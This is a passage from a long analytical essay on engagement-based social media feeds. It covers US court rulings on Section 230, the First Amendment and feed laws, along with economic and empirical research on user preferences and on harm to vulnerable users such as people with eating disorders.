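Weeks after *Moody*, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, applied the decision against a platform. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's feed had recommended to her. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The appeals court revived much of it in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024). Judge Patty Shwartz reasoned that if a compiled feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also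 the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects a service only against liability for what others provide. TikTok had conceded that the algorithm in the complaint was indistinguishable from those in *Moody*.

Recommending a video therefore counts as publishing someone else's speech in South Carolina but as the company's own speech in Pennsylvania. The woman in the example could sue over the diet videos she saw in Philadelphia, though she would still have to prove carelessness and causation. A judge in Charleston would dismiss her claim. How she found the videos might also matter. Shwartz noted that if Nylah had searched for the challenge, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos than a promoter of them.

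A company can consistently call its feed its own speech when a state tries to regulate it and other people's speech when a parent sues, although this seems unfair and the Third Circuit's reasoning appeals to that sense of unfairness. The editor of an anthology expresses a view by choosing the poems, and each poem is still the poet's. Congress may shield an activity that the Constitution also protects, and its response to the Prodigy case suggests that it did. Eric Goldman, a law professor, attacked the decision in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024). Even McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC who welcomed the result, had doubts about the court's reasoning (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, 2024).

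Judge Paul Matey also wanted the case to continue, but for a narrower reason. He read Section 230 as protecting a service that hosts a video, but not one that keeps recommending it to children after learning that it is dangerous. According to the lawsuit, TikTok knew that several children had already died. Matey's rule would fit a duty of care well because it depends on what the company knew. Its drawback is that a company also gains knowledge when someone complains about a video, so services might delete whatever anyone complained about. The Fourth Circuit rejected liability based on notice for that reason in 1997.

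### The California and New York feed laws in court

California's SB 976, which requires a parent's consent before a minor can have a personalised feed, has raised the question that *Moody* left open. NetChoice argued that all such feeds are speech. In 2024 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules but blocked the restriction on night-time notifications, as he recounts in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

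In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld most of that decision in a September 2025 opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson. The court described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' "revealed preferences." NetChoice could not show where each member's feed fell on that spectrum, so each company would have to bring its own case and evidence.

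Meta, TikTok and Google did so, and on 5 August 2026 Davila refused to suspend the rules for any of them. Each company had said that its feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the companies predict what will keep people engaged rather than decide what is interesting, and that the result is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. It made no difference to Davila that employees had chosen engagement as the objective.

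The mirror comparison fits how the diet video reached the top, because nobody at the company compared its message with that of the pottery lesson. It fits the formula less well, because someone decided that a comment should count five times as much as a completed video, and that decision affects everyone's feed. A newspaper editor who chases sales still exercises editorial judgment, but the editor has at least read the stories, while a system that ranks a video by who will finish it may use no information about what the video says. The First Amendment claim is therefore weakest for the kind of ranking that worries people most. Davila's ruling is preliminary, and fuller evidence about how each feed works could change the result.

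TikTok has lost under two opposite descriptions of its feed. The Third Circuit let a mother sue because the feed was TikTok's own speech, and Judge Davila let California regulate it because it probably was not. A court that kept to one description would normally leave a company with one protection. The First Amendment would cover a feed that is the company's own expression, and Section 230 would cover a feed that only reflects its users, because it would consist of other people's posts.

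New York's attorney general released the final rules for the state's similar law on 28 July 2026, so the law takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The trade group NetChoice objects in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that the state is trying to replace parents. New York is in a different federal circuit from California, so judges there need not follow the Ninth Circuit.

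### Whether an endless feed harms anyone without its content

Lawyers for injured users have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, as K.G.M.'s did in Los Angeles. Mike Masnick ridicules this approach in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, he argues, so the harm must come from the content. He quotes Goldman, who thinks the line between designing a service and publishing on it is "illusory", because the service consists of other people's posts and the design is how the company presents them. Masnick adds that showing the newest messages first on a forum is also a design choice, and a lawyer could blame it for some harm too.

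The paint example proves that content is necessary for the harm. It doesn't prove that the feature adds nothing. Suppose a company measures how long its users watch after midnight, on average, under four conditions (the numbers are invented):

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Paint drying | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| The usual videos | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

Masnick compares the two figures on the right, 1 and 45, and concludes that content matters. An injured user compares the two figures in the bottom row, where the same videos were available and autoplay added 15 minutes. Those extra minutes depended on both good videos and autoplay, and autoplay is the part the company built.

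The highest court in Massachusetts, the Supreme Judicial Court, reached a similar conclusion by interpreting the statute. On 10 April 2026, all six judges let *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* continue. The state had sued Meta over four groups of Instagram features: frequent notifications, endless scrolling with autoplay, disappearing posts, and rewards that arrive unpredictably. The last group includes a deliberate delay before a refreshed feed appears, which the state compared to a slot machine.

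The court held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for spreading information and bases that liability on what the information says. The state's claim met only the first condition, because it did not depend on what the posts said. The court found it "not controlling" that the features need some content to work. In a 2019 case against Amazon, the Fourth Circuit had held that a company that sells a faulty headlamp on its website cannot escape liability by pointing out that another firm wrote the product description.

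This reasoning avoids Goldman's objection. The judges agreed that the features are publishing tools, but they distinguished claims about harmful posts from claims that would be the same whatever the posts contained, so their decision does not depend on separating design from publication. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, Goldman complains that the ruling severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and perhaps eliminates it. Saying that it may eliminate Section 230 seems exaggerated, because the court explained that Section 230 had applied in many earlier cases, including M.P.'s, because the harm came from what other people had posted.

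In its ruling, the court took the state's allegations as true, and the state must still prove that the features keep teenagers on Instagram. Volokh (2026), in *Massachusetts High Court*, points out that the judges also did not decide whether Meta has a First Amendment defence.

Masnick's argument is much stronger against claims about ranking, because a company can turn off autoplay without changing the videos, but changing the ranking changes which videos the user sees. The woman recovering from an eating disorder objects to her feed because it shows dieting videos, so she would probably lose in Massachusetts, although her claim could go ahead in Pennsylvania. The 200,000 late-night viewers in the earlier example have a stronger claim. The company gave more weight to watch time because these viewers kept trying to leave, and they lost the same sleep whatever they watched. A Massachusetts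 judge might allow their claim, though ranking was not one of the four groups of features in the state's case.

### Early appeals and the cost of being right

On 10 August 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta had appealed too early in the federal litigation over social media addiction and dismissed the appeal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had held that Section 230 blocked some of the claims by states and school districts but not others, and Meta appealed without waiting for a trial. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Section 230 covers endless feeds, autoplay or any other design, and Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on those features still stand.

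The dispute was over whether Section 230 gives immunity from suit or only a defence to liability. A company with immunity from suit should not have to go through a trial, so it can appeal as soon as a judge rejects its defence. If it has only a defence to liability, it can wait, because an appeal court can reverse the judgment afterwards. Section 230 provides that where state law conflicts with it, "no cause of action may be brought" and nobody may be held liable. Meta argued that the first phrase would be pointless unless it barred the lawsuit itself. The Ninth Circuit thought Congress might have included both phrases to be thorough, and noted that other statutes grant immunity from suit explicitly. Four months earlier, the Massachusetts court had read the same words as Meta did. Meta could therefore appeal early in Massachusetts, where it lost on the design question, but not in California,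 where the appeal court has yet to consider that question.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fears that smaller services will suffer most. Suppose a support forum for people with eating disorders runs on donations of $40,000 a year, and someone sues it over a member's post. Getting the case dismissed at the start costs $30,000, and defending it through trial costs $500,000 (these numbers are invented). If the trial judge wrongly rejects its Section 230 defence, the forum will run out of money long before an appeal court can correct the mistake. Its owners may choose to delete any post that attracts a legal threat, or close the forum.

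The danger is real but limited, because a judge can still dismiss a weak case at the outset, and the ruling affects a service only when the judge has declined to do so. Judges can also allow an early appeal on a doubtful point of law, although Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta one in the cases brought by individuals. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that companies want early appeals partly to avoid handing over internal documents. Outsiders know what Meta's researchers found about teenagers largely because of such documents.

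By late August Meta had asked the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's decision. It had also sought review of a Nevada ruling that let the state's addictive-design claims proceed, MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* reported. The Nevada case would let the justices consider both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

### Adults' choices and the people who rely on a feed

The argument from adult freedom does not depend on the outcome of any of these cases. Adults may read until dawn, neglect their families to follow a football team, or play chess for 12 hours a day, and nobody expects the publisher, the club or the chessboard maker to pay for the consequences. Because people differ in what they find worthwhile, a jury that finds a feed too absorbing may really be judging that the feed is not worth people's time.

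A duty to protect a few people also changes what everyone else sees, because a cautious company will demote recovery videos along with harmful ones. Imagine a man with an eating disorder who lives in a small town and believes that only young women have the illness. One evening his feed shows him another man describing his recovery. He would never have searched for that video, because he did not know that other men had the illness. If the company had stopped recommending it, he would not have known what he had missed, so a jury hearing an injured user's case could not have heard from him about the help he lost.

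This is a strong argument against making companies liable for recommending lawful posts on difficult subjects. It also counts against the Third Circuit's decision, which allows claims over what a recommended video contains. It is a weak argument against a duty that concerns only autoplay, notifications or the length of a feed. The man would still see the recovery video if he had to tap to play it.

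A company that wants to respect adults' choices must still decide which to respect when those choices conflict. Someone might close the app at midnight, meaning to stop for the night, and reopen it a minute later. A system that learns only from her return will count it as a success, even if she would have welcomed the company's help in staying off the app.

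## Whether engagement measures what users want

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, and call this revealed preference. On this view, someone who watches videos for another hour has shown she preferred them to anything else she could have done, so ranking by engagement gives her what she wants. Her stated preference is what she tells a researcher she wants. People who see engagement as a failure of self-control rather than a choice give more weight to stated preferences.

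### A model in which two selves share one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judges by behaviour will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away. Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. It has four main quantities:

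- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time one item takes, such as sleep.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

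A visit has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase she wants to leave but cannot do so until an item fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two phases gives:

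items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If her expected welfare is negative, the reflective self does not open the app at all.

Raising p alone makes visits longer and reduces welfare by exactly W for each extra item. Raising q also makes visits longer, but it increases welfare as long as v is greater than W. Suppose that W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9 (the numbers are invented):

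| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stops opening the app) | 0 |

Her visits are longest when p is about 0.91, when she watches 20 items and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p changes, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. If the company instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.95, she would also watch 20 items, but her welfare would be 20. A company that looks only at the length of visits cannot tell these two cases apart.

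In practice, videos that are harder to stop watching may also be better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. Welfare now climbs from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls, while visits keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.93. In general, if v rises by *a* for each unit of p, more engagement means less welfare once

a/(1 − q) < W/(1 − p)²

The left side is what she gains from better videos while she is interested, and the right side is what she loses by staying too long afterwards. Engagement can therefore be a good guide to what she wants at first and a bad one later.

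The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which someone who thinks adults may enjoy what they like could reject. Its other assumptions favor platforms. The company is trying to make users happy, so the problem does not depend on greed. Users also foresee how a visit will go and open the app only if the visit is worthwhile, so on average the app leaves nobody worse off. The late-night viewers in the earlier example, who reopen the app a minute after closing it, don't seem to be making that calculation.

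### How much people pay to limit themselves

If users have trouble stopping, some of them should want help. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, which they summarise in *Digital addiction* (2026). Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

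The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the use was partly habit.

Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to do so, 89% used the limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People would have little reason to pay to block their own access to an app if everything they did on it was what they wanted.

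Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that people would use these services 31% (48 minutes a day) less if they had no self-control problems. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the first survey, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The 31% figure covers all use of the six services, including ordinary web browsing, and some people would overuse a chronological feed too, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. The participants were volunteers whom the researchers had guided through setting limits. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose. Endless feeds of short videos have also spread since 2020.

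*Digital Addiction* (2022) found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how their current use forms future habits. This makes the two-selves model seem optimistic, since it assumes that the reflective self anticipates the consequences of using a platform.

Even so, the estimated loss is modest, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users of social media. Estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Most people can therefore use an app too much and still be better off with it, so these figures support a duty to reduce overuse much better than they support a ban.

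### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Those estimates of users' gains may be too high, because they assume that everybody else stays on the platform. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). The researchers told the students that their answers would later be compared with random offers, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

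| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have also offered the other participants money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

When everyone on campus has TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off than if nobody had it. Leaving alone would make that user another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so the user stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that fear of missing out was the main reason for staying for 76% of the Instagram users who wished Instagram didn't exist, and for 40% of the TikTok users who wished the same of TikTok. For comparison, only 5% of students wanted a world without map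 apps.

A student could be caught in this trap even if she had perfect self-control or a feed that exactly matched her considered tastes. Neither a different ranking nor a time limit that applied only to her would free her. The trap is therefore weak evidence about whether a company ranked its posts carelessly, but it undermines the argument that people must benefit from a platform because they choose to use it.

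Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so the participants were self-selected. The researchers had promised a mass departure only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of it happening at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt about the departure probably did not create the result.

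### Whether users like what engagement ranking selects

The experiments on limits and mass departures concern whole apps. To study ranking itself, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each participant, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

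Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets Twitter selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets Twitter selected expressed much more anger, and more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with the chronological feed, but the extra time evidently did not mean that users liked the tweets much better.

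Engagement ranking did slightly better than no ranking at all, so these results do not show that it gives people what they dislike. But the improvement was small given how much data it uses about each user. The study also covered only the first ten tweets each person was shown at one point in time, and the algorithm may have previously suggested the accounts they followed.

A longer experiment on the same platform, by then renamed X, also found more engagement without a clear benefit. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. It also made some of their political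 opinions more conservative and led them to follow conservative activists. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not shift in the opposite direction. A feed can therefore change what users want from it, which makes it harder to treat their later clicks as independent evidence that the ranking serves them well.

Replacing engagement with a worthier aim does not necessarily please users either. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as feeds that favoured constructive posts or added reliable news. Together, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, but they also made people's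 reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, mainly because of the added news and a feed of posts that challenged political stereotypes.

When researchers changed the feeds, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but on X it rose by 0.32 minutes. X's ranking was evidently not keeping people on the site for as long as it could have, so a company cannot assume that every change to its ranking will reduce engagement. The effects could be larger on phones, where the researchers could not change the feeds.

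### The reminder that kept people awake

One of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

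Use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose 14.75% during the campaign, and total use rose 2.18%. The boost stopped after a user had received one reminder. Since the platform shows the average user about 400 videos a day, the boost changed at most 0.25% of a day's recommendations. Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Eight weeks later, the boosted group's night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

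Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the recommender system new information about users' tastes. The system had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data showing that those users liked them. When they watched the reminders, it began recommending more related entertainment, including games, anime and sports. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed did not control, stayed the same, which suggests that the celebrities had not simply made people fonder of the whole app.

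The experiment is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but it is less clear why. The mix of videos changed very little. Games, which gained the most, went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07% during the campaign. Luo and colleagues think the system also became better at choosing videos within each category, because users watched a larger share of what it recommended.

The study describes this as a better match between users and content. In the two-selves model, though, a user watches more both when the videos are better and when they are harder to stop watching. The study did not measure users' welfare, so we cannot tell from it which of these happened. Some viewers may have discovered something they loved, but others probably stayed up too late watching. A company that tests a safety feature should therefore keep measuring viewing time after the feature is removed, and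 should also ask people how they feel about the extra time.

### Whether stated preferences are any more reliable

Asking people what they want also has problems, because the answer can depend on the question. Among the TikTok users in Bursztyn and colleagues' study, 60% would have paid something for a four-week, campus-wide departure from the app, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The two questions differ in scope and duration, but a regulator could reach a different conclusion about which app users wanted to be rid of if it relied on one question rather than the other.

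How users are asked what they want also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared a baseline feed with feeds built from what people said they wanted. When participants gave their preferences in an interview, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% the baseline. When they filled in a structured form, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A settings page full of sliders might therefore fail even if users know what they want.

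People may also give the answer that makes them look good. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with poor sources. To reduce this bias, the researchers asked participants to design a feed for an invented person. That may have made them franker, but people don't necessarily want for themselves what they would choose for someone else. The study also excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

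Users' considered preferences are not always admirable either. Milli and colleagues reordered participants' tweets by what they said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards opponents. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that better feeds will reduce political division, but it matters less to a duty owed to individual users, because they are entitled to their prejudices.

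These objections are strongest against answers that require no sacrifice. They are much weaker against evidence from participants who set limits on their own phones and offered money to keep them. Setting a limit is also behaviour, and it reveals a preference as much as watching does. A revealed-preference economist who counts the extra video a user watches at midnight should also count the limit she set the day before, but engagement ranking usually counts only the video.

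### Whether companies already have reason to satisfy users

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that a platform needs to keep its users over time. Users who regretted their visits would leave, so a company that aims for long-term retention should end up serving its users well.

Companies do pursue retention. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest spent two months in 2025 testing a system trained to bring people back, with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Evidence also suggests that shallow engagement is a poor way to retain users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined barely active users, about 4% of whom went on to use the service regularly. After adjusting for how many items each person had seen, several shallow kinds of engagement were associated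 with a lower chance of becoming a regular user, while saving items was still associated with a higher one.

Satisfaction and profit can also rise together. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video platform that used answers to satisfaction questionnaires to train its ranking. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, users reported more satisfaction and watched for longer. A company that gets both results doesn't need a law to make it improve its feed. However, a week is too short to show whether users still liked the change once it had become a habit.

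The two-selves model supports the retention argument only in part. The user in the numerical example quits when p reaches 0.92, so a company that wants to keep her must keep p below that. But she comes back whether p is 0.9 and her welfare is 1, or p is 0 and her welfare is 10. The need to retain her stops the company from offering a feed that is worse for her than no feed, but gives it little reason to offer her much more than that. A better app could tempt her away, but if her friends stayed behind, she might be in the same position as the students who would not leave TikTok on their own.

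People also return for reasons other than satisfaction. Allcott and colleagues found that past use increases later use, and many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied kept returning to apps they wished did not exist. The sleep reminders would look like a success if judged by retention, since people were still using the app more at night two months later.

Milli and colleagues predicted that engagement-ranked tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms choose their algorithms partly by whether users come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt sadder, more anxious and, above all, angrier.

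A company could find out how many of its regular users return against their own wishes by offering a random half of them a time limit like the one in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, set in advance and hard to override. If most of them ignored it, the company could fairly say that they come back because they want to. If many used it and then spent much less time on the app, the company would be overestimating how much they wanted to be there if it judged by their earlier visits.

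## Whether engagement-based ranking harms vulnerable people, and how that can be shown

To show that engagement-based ranking harms vulnerable people, researchers have to establish first that it shows these people different posts, or keeps them watching for longer, than another ranking would, and second that this damages their health. Evidence that people regret the time they spend on a feed does not establish the second step, because they can regret it without becoming ill. Few studies cover both steps. Many measure the effect of social media as a whole, which includes bullying, messages from friends and lost sleep as well as ranked posts.

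### What the companies' own researchers found

During the 2023–24 school year, Instagram's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using the app, then examined a sample of the content they had seen over three months. "Eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of the sample for the 223 who often felt bad, compared with 3.3% for the others. The label covered posts displaying or judging people's bodies as well as posts about disordered eating. According to *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, Meta's screening tools, designed to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the content it considered possibly unsuitable for teenagers.

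The researchers looked at actual posts instead of relying on teenagers' memories, so the threefold difference is fairly solid. They could not tell what caused it, and noted that unhappy teenagers might be seeking such posts out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor who reviewed the study for Reuters, replied that much of what people see comes from the feed and not from searches. Both could be right, because a girl who dislikes her body may linger on pictures of thinner girls, and the feed will then show her more of them. In that case, her unhappiness came first, and the company's responsibility would depend on whether the extra posts made it worse, which the study did not test.

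Facebook's internal researchers warned in March 2020 that Instagram's Explore page, which an algorithm fills, can send users deep into harmful content. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had body image issues. On the other 11 problems in the research, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

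The correction is fair, but both sides relied on girls' own opinions about what had caused their feelings. A girl cannot know how she would have felt without Instagram, so her opinion is equally weak evidence that the app worsens her body image and that it relieves her loneliness. Adults gave similar answers. In an internal survey of 50,590 people in ten countries, summarised in Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens*, 26% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their appearance, and 23% said the same of posts that made them feel better about their bodies.

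Company figures on problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that disrupts daily life, depend heavily on the definition. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court quotes a 2022 presentation that reported "behaviors associated with problematic use" in 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week. In 2019 Facebook's researchers published an estimate of 3.1% for the site's American users, based on a survey of 20,000 people. The researchers counted only people who reported both a lack of control and serious effects on sleep, work or relationships. These users were more likely than others to be going through an event such as a break-up. They also spent a smaller share of their time on the News Feed and a larger share looking at people's profiles, so ranking probably did not fully explain their problematic use.

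### What test accounts and real viewing histories reveal

Researchers can test how ranking responds to a signal by creating accounts and controlling what they do. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, set up 30 new TikTok accounts in January 2026 and had software operate them for a week. On the first day, each account searched either for phrases expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", or for help with depression. It then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day. Some accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than other videos, some did the reverse, and some watched every video for the same few seconds. None liked a video or followed anyone.

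Accounts that lingered on mental health videos were recommended 18 a day, about 45% of their recommendations. Accounts that skipped them got about five a day, and the neutral accounts got six to eight. Searching for help instead of expressing distress barely changed these numbers. It brought more supportive videos, but potentially harmful ones kept appearing, including some about suicide and self-harm.

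Since the accounts behaved alike in other respects, this is strong evidence that TikTok responds to watching by itself. It is weaker evidence for the study's conclusion that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, because every account had searched and there were none without a search to compare them with. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) also measured feeds before the search, using accounts that posed as people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. Before the search, 9% to 44% of the videos in their feeds were harmful, depending on the country and age. In searches for harmful material the share was 35% to 56%, and afterwards the feeds returned to their earlier level.

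A user's age seems to affect what TikTok shows them less than the platform's rules for minors would suggest. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found minimal differences between what TikTok showed youth and adult accounts, though they describe their results as preliminary.

All these studies rely on software to label videos. When Jamie and colleagues checked their software's labels for potentially harmful videos against a person's on a sample of 100, the software scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. That is accurate enough to compare accounts but not to measure precisely how much harmful material TikTok shows. Because the accounts are run by software, the studies also cannot show whether the videos lead to eating disorders in users.

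Real viewing histories give more direct evidence about the people at risk. In a study published in 2024, 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without gave the psychologist Scott Griffiths and his colleagues their TikTok records, which covered more than a million videos. The feeds of those with eating disorders contained more than four times as many dieting videos and over 40 times as many "toxic" videos promoting eating disorders, though the second ratio is so large partly because the other group saw hardly any. A later review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), adds that the two groups spent the same amount of time on the app. People with eating disorders were much more likely to be shown dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them, for instance by liking them.

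This matches the invented user from the worked example, who watches diet videos to the end but rarely likes them. It also suggests why screen-time studies could miss the harm, since two people can each spend an hour on TikTok and see very different things. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 British adults aged 18 to 25 who had experienced disordered eating. Participants said that watching one harmful video brought more, and that recovery videos sometimes led to harmful ones.

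Whether the videos make people worse is a separate question. In one experiment, 273 women aged 18 to 28 watched under ten minutes of TikTok videos, and those who saw material promoting anorexia were less satisfied with their bodies afterwards. Griffiths and colleagues cite several experiments with similar short-term results. They conclude that researchers still do not know whether months of using TikTok make an eating disorder worse.

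### Studies that follow the same people for years

In a cohort study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can see whether heavier use tends to come before depression or after it. The cohort studies of TikTok and eating disorders are small. Griffiths and colleagues describe one that followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months. It found no effect in either direction between TikTok use and body image, but it had far too few participants to detect a modest one. Another followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive dieting, and both the disordered eating and the engagement increased over time.

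Larger cohort studies have examined social media use in general, with conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10 for three years. When children used social media more than their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be slightly worse a year later, while worse symptoms did not predict heavier use. But a 2026 study of about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

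Loss of control over screen use may matter more than the time spent on it. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) tracked 4,285 American children and found that those whose social media use became increasingly compulsive were about twice as likely to report suicidal behaviour, whereas total screen time at the start was not associated with it. Compulsive use could still be an early sign of distress rather than its cause. None of these cohorts recorded how companies ranked the posts that participants saw.

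### Experiments in which people leave a platform

Randomly assigning people to stay on or leave a platform lets researchers test whether using it affects mental health, without confusing this with the effect of mental health on use. In the largest experiment of this kind, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults. They paid some to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election and compared them with people who left for only one week. An index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram.

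These improvements were small and unevenly spread. The Facebook result came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram result from women under 25, although the researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory. The older group is easy to overlook when lawsuits and legislation focus on children.

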